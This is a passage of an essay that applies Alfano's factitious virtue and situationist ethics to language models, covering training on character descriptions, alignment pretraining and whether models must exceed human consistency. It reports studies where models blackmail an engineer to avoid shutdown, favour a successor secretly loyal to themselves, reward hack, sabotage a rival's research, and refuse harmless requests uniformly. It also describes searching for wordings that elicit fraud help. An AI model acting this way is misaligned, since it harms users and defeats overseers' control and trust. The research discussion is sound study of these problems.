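Alfano suggests that people create good situations as well as look for them, much as they can cook healthy meals instead of just choosing between restaurants. For example, Ruth's hospital could let staff report mistakes without fear of punishment. This would help even nurses who had never thought about their own weaknesses.

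Alfano supports this approach partly with evidence about the feeling of being watched. In one experiment, people using an honesty box in a university tearoom paid 2.76 times as much per drink in weeks when a picture of eyes hung nearby as in weeks with a picture of flowers. This effect is now in doubt, because two 2017 meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found no evidence that pictures of eyes make people more generous. However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues found that they reduce antisocial behaviour, which arguably includes failing to pay for tea.

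In another experiment that Alfano cites, players contributed 59% more to a shared fund when they could see photographs of the other players. This effect of real observers is less surprising, because people who can be identified have a reputation to protect. It is also less useful for producing honesty that lasts when nobody is looking.

### Calling someone honest

In the doctoral thesis *Factitious Virtue*, Alfano (2011) proposes that praising people for a virtue they lack can make them act as if they had it. Alfano calls the result factitious virtue and develops the idea in the book *Character as Moral Fiction* (2013).

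The thesis compares such praise to a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the head of a central bank announces that the stock market will crash tomorrow, people may sell their shares and cause the crash. Even someone who thinks the announcement is nonsense has a reason to sell if she expects others to believe it. The prediction was false or baseless when the banker made it, but announcing it publicly made it true.

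Suppose Ben is about as honest as anyone else, and a manager tells a meeting that they can always trust his figures. Ben may come to think of himself as honest and want to act accordingly. He also knows that his colleagues now expect honesty from him, and that they know he knows it, so giving a false figure would have worse consequences for him than before.

Alfano thinks the praise has to be plausible as well as public. If Ben's colleagues had caught him inventing figures last week, neither he nor they would believe it. Ben also needs a correct idea of what honesty involves, or he may live up to the wrong standard. Alfano advises against labelling people with vices, since a man everyone calls a liar may come to act like one.

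Even when the method works, it does not make Ben honest in the Aristotelian sense. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Character as Moral Fiction* describes the result as behaviour in accordance with virtue rather than *from* virtue. Ben might be acting honestly to protect his reputation. But Aristotle thought that people become honest by doing honest things, so factitious honesty could conceivably be a stage towards real honesty.

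### Tidy children, voters and cheaters

Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen published the central experiment in 1975. Adults at a school repeatedly told one group of ten- and eleven-year-olds that they ought to be tidy, and told another group that they already were. According to Alfano, the children urged to be tidy improved briefly and then returned to their old habits, while those praised as tidy stayed tidier for an extended period.

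One explanation is that "you should be tidy" implies "you are not tidy", so the first group may have heard a criticism and behaved accordingly. Another is that children resist obvious attempts to change them, and praise is a less obvious attempt.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the number of children suggests, because classmates copy one another. If 30 children hear the same announcement and their tidiness correlates at .2 with that of their classmates, they provide about as much information about the announcement's effect as four or five independent children (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 4.4).

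Other early studies found similar effects. Alfano cites two from the late 1970s. In one, children who were called charitable gave more than children who were urged to give. In the other, participants who were told they were cooperative or competitive behaved accordingly in a game. In 1980 Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch found that adults were more likely to vote after hearing that their survey answers identified them as likely voters. These results agree with one another, but the early results on disgust did too, and none of these studies had the safeguards of a modern registered replication.

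A subtler version of the method changes only whether a question uses a noun or a verb. In a 2011 study, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked people shortly before an election how important it was to them either "to be a voter" or "to vote". In the larger of two turnout experiments, with 214 people, 90% of those asked about being a voter voted, compared with 79% of those asked about voting. In the smaller one, the figures were 96% and 82%.

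Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated this experiment with thousands of people in 2016 and found no significant effect. Bryan's team objected that the elections were low-profile primaries, in which being a voter might mean less to people. Gerber's team then tried again and still found no effect. In 2019 Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the first replication and argued that most reasonable analyses of its data do show an effect. They may be right that the wording sometimes matters, but changing one word is unlikely to raise turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points in general.

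Bryan also worked on a 2013 study of cheating in which people reported their own coin tosses and earned money for each head. Those who read "please don't be a cheater" claimed fewer heads than those who read "please don't cheat". The proposed explanation, as with the voting result, is that people care more about what they are than about what they do on one occasion. The trouble with the voting result is therefore a reason to be cautious about this one.

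Labels can also backfire. Bryan and colleagues reported that young children helped more when adults talked about "being a helper" instead of "helping". But Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later found that, among children who had tried to help and failed, those who had heard about "being a helper" were less willing to try again. A child who spills the milk while helping may decide that she is not a helper, even if she still thinks that helping is good.

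### Deception and fading

If the manager does not believe that Ben is unusually honest, her praise looks like a lie. Alfano answers that the praise is a disguised command, closer to "be honest" than to a description of Ben. But if the command works only because Ben mistakes it for a sincere description, the manager is still manipulating him, and he would have good reason to resent it if he found out.

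It would be more honest for her to praise something Ben actually did, such as admitting an error nobody else had noticed, or to say openly that she expects him to be honest and trusts that he will be. The second option still sets a public expectation without a false report. An experiment comparing it with false praise would show how much of the effect depends on deception.

Praise might also make people behave worse. Research on *moral licensing* suggests that people who feel they have proved their goodness sometimes allow themselves a lapse. Alfano thinks that both effects are real and occur under different conditions. But Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott concluded in 2019 that publication bias had probably inflated the evidence for licensing.

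The effect of a label may fade once people stop repeating it, unless good conduct and other people's expectations sustain each other. Suppose that Ben reports his figures honestly 80% of the time when his colleagues trust him and 60% of the time when they don't, and that they trust him as long as he is honest at least 75% of the time. Once he has their trust, he is honest often enough to keep it. But if a bad month brings him down to 70%, they stop trusting him, his honesty falls to 60%, and he cannot regain their trust without help. The same people in the same office can settle into either pattern, which is one way conduct could be very stable without depending much on character.

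### Descriptions of character for models

Developers of language models also write descriptions of the character they hope to produce. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public example, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude's tone may vary between a casual chat and a technical discussion, but its character and values should stay fundamentally stable, which is much the same consistency that situationists say people lack.

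Parts of the document resemble Alfano's proposal. It suggests that Claude's commitment to safety and ethics may be partly a matter of "choice and self-interpretation" rather than an existing fact. Unlike the manager's praise of Ben, it does not present its description as already accurate. Askell and colleagues write that training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character and conduct will probably not fit their vision. The document is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, and only experiments can show whether training on such descriptions works.

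### Stories about good and bad AI

Models learn from text that includes a lot of fiction and commentary about dangerous AI. Some researchers worry about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model trained on descriptions of badly behaved AI behaves badly as a result. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on different text.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other). All four then answered questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers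 or one secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions that the added documents did not cover, while the bad examples had little effect. A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the bad action 50% of the time, which is about how often the worst-scoring model chose it. Negative text about AI seems to have weakened a preference for good actions more than it created a preference for bad ones.

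Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

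These results show that the text changed the models' answers, because the researchers controlled what each model read. They are weaker evidence about conduct, because the models were far smaller than leading ones and only chose between two written actions. The researchers also ran each kind of training only once, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it chose the other, which is closer to teaching by example than to attaching a label, such as calling Ben honest.

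### From stories to actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing conduct by testing Anthropic's models as agents in fictional workplaces. In one test, an agent about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail him. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

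Demonstrations of good behaviour were less effective on their own. Across three tests that tempted the model to misbehave, it did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced this rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an instruction that encouraged the AI to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The resulting model misbehaved about 3% of the time. This is a little like a child who at first needs a parent's reminder to behave well and later doesn't, although the model learned from finished examples, not by practising.

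However, the new character did not fully carry over between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage a rival's research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A name is morally irrelevant, yet the model's good conduct seems to depend on it. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, much as an employee might recite the company's values without sharing them. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

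A model's behaviour may also depend on what it learns about the meaning of an action. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Anthropic's research on *reward hacking*, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Models that learned to do this also misbehaved in unrelated ways. The problem disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character. This resembles Alfano's warning about vice labels, since a model that has learned "AI systems that do this are bad" may generalise from one bad act to many. But describing good AI does not always prevent this, as Tice's team found that their documents did not stop narrow bad training from causing wider misbehaviour.

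### Self-image and parameters

The experiments on children and on models are both causal, because researchers changed the description and measured what followed. But it is only an analogy to say that descriptions work the same way in both. Ben hears the praise once, remembers it, and can reject it as flattery. His self-image and his wish not to disappoint people explain why it might affect him. Training on a description changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the change remains in later conversations that never mention the description, even if nobody expects anything of the model.

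A description in a prompt is closer to Ben's case, because it affects the model only while it is present. Researchers could test the comparison by telling a model in some prompts that it is honest, and in others that it is honest and that everyone in the conversation knows this. If the second kind of prompt had no additional effect, other people's expectations would not be influencing the model as they influence people in Alfano's account.

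### Managing the contexts in which models work

Shaw and colleagues apply the situationists' practical advice to models more directly. They suggest that developers should keep models away from contexts that make them behave badly, just as a recovering alcoholic should avoid bars. For example, an application could gather the facts in one step, cut the prompt down to the core facts of the case, and then make the decision in a separate step. They also want to place moral responsibility on the people who design and deploy models instead of on the models.

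They did not test these measures. The first, shortening the prompt to its core facts, would be hard to apply in mental health counselling, where they advise particular caution because unpleasant stories affected the models most. A client's distress is often the most important fact in the conversation, and removing it would make the advice worse. Deciding which facts are core takes the same judgement that the models sometimes lack, so the step that shortens the prompt could make the mistakes it is supposed to prevent.

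Developers can also change models' roles, as Srinivasan's team did by appointing a safety lead. A better arrangement of roles can improve a group's behaviour without improving any model's character.

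## Whether models should meet a standard that people fail

Changing the order of the considerations in a dilemma can change a language model's verdict, but the order of cases also affects professional philosophers' verdicts. A developer could therefore complain that critics hold models to a standard that nobody meets. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers and rejects this objection in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*

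### The parity argument

Lazar gives the objection only one sentence. A fuller version would go like this:

1. Most people are morally inconsistent.
2. We still count many of them as good enough to trust.
3. So inconsistency alone does not show that a person lacks acceptable values.
4. We should judge models by the same standard as people.
5. So inconsistency alone does not show that a model lacks acceptable values.

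The first three steps are fairly convincing. A woman who pads her expense claims but would never read a friend's diary has some decent values, even if she is not consistently honest. But the trust in step 2 usually has limits. A company that trusts its treasurer still hires an auditor, and parents may leave their children with a friend they would never lend money to.

Step 4 is much easier to dispute. Even if it is true, a model's inconsistency may still be harmful, and developers may still need to reduce it. Most drivers let their attention wander, but that is no reason to build self-driving cars with similar lapses. Defenders of virtue ethics similarly say that virtue can be the right aim even if few people achieve it.

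Nokhiz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to the parity argument. They argue that internal coherence is a prerequisite for alignment, the effort to give a model acceptable values, because it is hard to align a model that cannot stick to its own principles. This is plausible for any single issue. If a model approves of lying to dying patients on Monday and condemns it on Tuesday, nobody can say whether its view is acceptable.

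But the same model might refuse every request to help poison someone. In the experiments by Nokhiz's team, 24 of the 36 combinations of model, ethical theory and scenario produced no contradictions. Developers can find out how a model behaves on one issue even if it is incoherent about another.

### Four standards

Suppose a city's housing office uses a model to decide which tenants get more time to pay their rent. Its decisions are usually sensible, but 15% of them would change if the facts of each case came in a different order. Whether that is acceptable depends on the standard set for the model.

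| Standard | What it requires | Does the housing model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | No more inconsistency than is usual among people | Possibly, since order affects people too |
| Virtuous person | Responding to the relevant facts, for the right reasons, in every kind of situation | No |
| Trained professional | Treating like cases alike within the role, and explaining decisions | No, unless the office corrects for order |
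| Full logical coherence | No contradictions among any of its judgements | No, but neither does anyone else |

The parity argument is strongest when the standard is the average person, a standard models already exceed by some measures. Lazar reports that models are better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of written cases, and that irrelevant material barely affects this ability. Shaw and colleagues find that irrelevant stories change models' choices. These findings can both be true, because a model can list the right considerations and still choose badly.

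Pooled judgements can also be less coherent than those of the individuals. Snoswell and colleagues raise this problem for attempts to measure models against pooled human opinion. For example, three officials might agree that a tenant deserves more time if and only if he lost his income through no fault of his own and has a realistic plan to pay. Ann thinks both conditions are met, Bob thinks only the first is, and Cara thinks only the second is. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also denies that the tenant deserves more time.

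A majority then believes the tenant was not at fault, a majority believes his plan is realistic, and a majority believes he does not deserve more time. Each of the three officials is consistent, but a model trained to match the majority on each question would contradict itself.

The standard of the virtuous person is much higher, and nobody knows how to test whether a model meets it. Virtue requires acting for the right reasons, and models can produce good reasons for almost any verdict. Snoswell's team reviewed 69 evaluations, and none investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

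The professional standard is more useful. A judge hearing tenancy cases has to treat similar tenants similarly, but she does not have to reconcile her views on abortion with her views on eating meat. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) argues that the coherence we should demand of a model depends on what people need it for. A model that supplies entertaining trivia does not have to show that its answers follow from consistently applied general principles, but judges and hospital ethics committees have to show this for their decisions, so that the people affected can check that they are fair.

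Situationists can accept this standard too, because it requires something like a local trait, such as fairness in tenancy cases, and they agree that people can have local traits. This weakens the objection that nobody meets the standard, although the order effects among philosophers suggest that expertise alone is not enough to meet it.

The professional standard is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a tutor and, an hour later, as a financial adviser. Users also bring it problems that its developers did not anticipate. Lazar thinks this is the most important reason to want coherence. If a model's judgements do not fit together, its good behaviour in familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones.

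Full logical coherence is too demanding a standard, and attempts to measure it can penalise sensible answers. Nokhiz's team asked models about someone whose mother has dementia and wakes every morning asking for her dead husband. Llama said in one answer that whether it is right to lie to her depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. The researchers treated these answers as inconsistent because the two conditions differ in meaning, but a thoughtful friend could easily say both.

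*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that rules of coherence normally govern states like beliefs, and that it is unclear whether they extend to machine learning models. The housing office does not have to settle this, because an arbitrary decision is unfair to a tenant whether or not the model that made it believes anything.

### When copies fail together

One reason to hold models to a higher standard than people is that many copies of the same model can share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, independently of one another. On average, 10 of them make one each day. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model replace them, and some circumstance triggers a shared flaw in every copy on 1% of days. The average is still 10 mistakes a day, but all 1,000 copies make their mistakes on the same days.

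But 20 or more of the officials will fail together on only about 0.3% of days, and the chance that all of them fail on a given day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. The copies, by contrast, all fail together on 1% of days.

The copies are better in one respect, because on 99% of days none of them fails, while at least one official fails almost every day. Shared flaws matter most when one decision-maker is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two independent officials checking the same case will both get it wrong about one time in 10,000, compared with one time in 100 for two copies with the shared flaw. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the copies' agreement can also make a wrong answer look reliable.

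Buying models from several companies may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of models acting in financial markets, reports that errors were more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Whether this is also true of moral errors is an open question.

Variety has a drawback if it means using worse decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that using several algorithms has an informational advantage over using one, provided that the single algorithm is no better than any of the others. It casts doubt on a more common objection, that a single algorithm makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can seem best to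 each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

People and copies of a model differ less sharply in practice. Human failures are correlated, and if situationists are right, hurry or a passive crowd can push many people in the same direction at once. Copies of a model also receive different prompts, so a flaw that depends on an unusual phrase will appear only in conversations that contain the phrase.

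### Searching for the weak spot

If only unusual wordings make a model misbehave, their rarity gives less protection when someone is looking for them. Suppose that one wording in 1,000 gets a model to help with a fraud. A user who asks once has a 0.1% chance of using such a wording. Someone who tries 3,000 wordings at random has about a 95% chance of finding one, and can then reuse it or share it. A con artist could not make 3,000 attempts on the same bank clerk, because the clerk would remember the first few.

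A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring in a model than in a person. But developers can run the same search before releasing a model and fix the failures they find. No employer can test a new clerk that thoroughly, which is another reason to expect more of the model.

Random inconsistency is also unusually easy to reduce in a model. Lazar suggests that a model whose answers vary may still produce a clear result over many attempts. If a model gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers will match that verdict about 98% of the time.

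However, a majority vote also makes systematic errors more consistent. If an irrelevant story lowers the chance of the right verdict to 40%, the majority of nine answers will be right only about 27% of the time. The housing office would do better to present each case in both orders and send it to a person when the verdicts differ.

Lazar's own reply to the parity argument is that people are often incoherent, but their consciences, their neighbours and the threat of being held to account limit the damage. Some of these safeguards do not fit models well. A tenant can appeal to a second official if the first makes a strange decision, but another copy of the same model may only repeat the mistake. Lazar thinks developers may be able to build equivalents of some human safeguards, and that human limitations should not restrict what we aim for in AI.

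This reply shows that step 4 of the parity argument leaves out one reason we trust inconsistent people, which is the arrangements around them. A model with the same faults but without those arrangements deserves less trust. This does not show that every model needs to be more coherent than people, because an office could instead have a person hear the appeals.

### Do people already judge machines differently?

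People do not always apply the same moral norms to humans and machines. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments in which 316 people judged either a human or a robot in a version of the trolley problem. Participants had a stronger expectation that the robot should sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

These experiments measured which action people wanted, so they do not show that people demand more consistency from machines. They also do not justify a double standard. People might be right to expect something different of a robot, or their expectations might just come from films about coldly logical robots. A higher standard for models needs a relevant difference between models and people, such as the fact that copies of a model can fail together.

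More recent research suggests that people may be too generous to language models. Queloz cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the ethicist who writes a *New York Times* advice column. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice about trolley-like dilemmas shifted users' judgements more than they realised.

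Inconsistency is more serious in a popular adviser than in a private person. A person who changes his mind about the trolley problem every week may confuse a few friends, but a model that does so can push many people in different directions for no good reason, and they may not notice.

### Consistent but wrong

Models can also be consistent in the wrong way. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models would help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule was like. xAI's Grok was willing to help in almost any case, even with many obviously harmful requests. Gemini and Claude were better at telling the cases apart.

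The problem with the GPT models and Grok in this test was that they behaved too consistently. A security guard who enforces every rule without exception is predictable, but he will also stop people from leaving through a locked fire exit during a fire.

### Whether ethics is coherent

A deeper objection is that morality itself may not form a coherent system. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Queloz contrasts morality with geography, where truths have to fit together because they describe a single world. If one map puts Paris west of Prague and another puts it east, at least one is wrong, and whoever notices the conflict should look for the mistake.

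Value pluralists deny that truths about values must fit together in this way. They think there are many distinct values, that these sometimes conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking can settle every conflict. When the mother with dementia asks for her husband, honesty is a reason to tell her that he is dead, and kindness is a reason not to. Her daughter is not mistaken to feel that both matter. If she lies, she may reasonably regret it, because she was still dishonest with her mother.

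Queloz argues that in factual subjects, a language model might in principle fill gaps in its training data and correct errors by checking what fits with everything else. This method will work less well in ethics if ethical truth is not systematic. Queloz also criticises researchers who extracted moral requirements from a model and filtered them for consistency, because the filter removes part of the truth if the requirements really do conflict.

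Value pluralism is controversial. Utilitarians think every apparent conflict is a question about how to produce the most good, and Kantians think real moral duties cannot conflict. But even if pluralists are right, their view does not excuse most of the inconsistency that researchers have found in models. For example, a conflict between honesty and kindness does not justify favouring whichever one is listed as option A.

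Pluralism might excuse some variation in very close cases. Queloz discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A career in philosophy and one in consulting might be on a par. Chang thinks people have to settle such choices by deciding what matters more to them, not by flipping a coin, and Queloz argues that nobody else, including an AI model, can make that decision for them.

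When someone asks a model which career to choose, the best answer may be to explain what each would require them to give up and leave the decision to them. The housing office can't do that, because it has to decide. If two tenants have equally strong cases, giving one of them two weeks and the other four is unfair, even if either period would have been reasonable alone.

### Reasonable instead of correct

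Snoswell and colleagues accept that thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions, and propose that researchers test whether models are reasonable instead of whether they match an approved answer. In their account, a reasonable agent:

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- can justify them with adequate reasons,
- is consistent across morally similar situations, and
- makes mistakes that are themselves reasonable.

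The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people who disagree about morality can still aim to cooperate. Cooperation is easier with someone who responds predictably and reliably honours the reasons they have accepted. Researchers have mostly not measured these qualities in models. Of the 69 evaluations in the review, 52 compared models' answers with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

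This is a better standard than full coherence, because it allows for disagreement without allowing arbitrary decisions. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and that will be controversial for issues such as assisted suicide. Models must also still be consistent, since consistency is one of the four requirements. Lazar similarly holds that a coherent agent does not have to stick to everything it has said before, but should treat an apparent contradiction as a problem to resolve.

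### Good conduct in the training text

Demanding good conduct from models is pointless if training cannot produce it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this might be difficult because, if virtue is rare, the text that models learn from may contain few examples of people behaving well under adverse conditions. In stories, a character's terrible day may even serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. Training a model to predict likely text would then conflict with training it to behave well.

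Post-training can reduce the conflict by changing which sort of character a model imitates. Suppose that 10% of the characters in the training text behave decently 95% of the time after a terrible morning, and the others only 50% of the time. A model that imitated a character at random would behave decently about 55% of the time. If post-training made it imitate the steadier characters 90% of the time, that figure would rise to about 90%, even though the original text was the same. Good examples can therefore be rare, as long as there are enough for the model to learn from. Models made better choices after Kutasov's and Tice's teams trained them on descriptions of admirable AI, which is some evidence that training can work like this.

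Shaw's own results fit the explanation less well, because a shortage of good behaviour under adversity cannot explain why even neutral stories made Llama's answers so much worse. In some cases, training models to follow instructions also made Llama and Qwen more sensitive to irrelevant stories, possibly because it taught them to treat everything in a prompt as important. Researchers could test the explanation about rare virtue directly by training one copy of a model on stories of people who behave well after a bad morning, and another on stories of people who behave well after an ordinary one.

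Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury have tested how coherent models' preferences are. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. For example, a medicine might cure more people in each version. Models chose between each version and various unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose the medicine at least as often when it cures 1,000 people as when it cures 100.

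Lazar gives a score for only one base model, a version of GLM 4.5 that had only been pretrained, and it scored 10%. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, which Lazar calls a vast improvement. Some of the remaining failures may be due to chance, because the researchers made each comparison only 20 times. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50% and 55%, they would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time.

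The best models probably differed from the base model in more than their post-training, so the comparison can't show how much post-training contributed to the improvement. But models were more coherent about statements similar to those that post-training is likely to cover. Lazar suspects that, on unfamiliar subjects, a model falls back on the jumble of characters it learned in pretraining. This is still untested, but if it is true, the housing office might get steady decisions about ordinary rent arrears and erratic ones about a tenant whose problem is unlike anything in the model's post-training.
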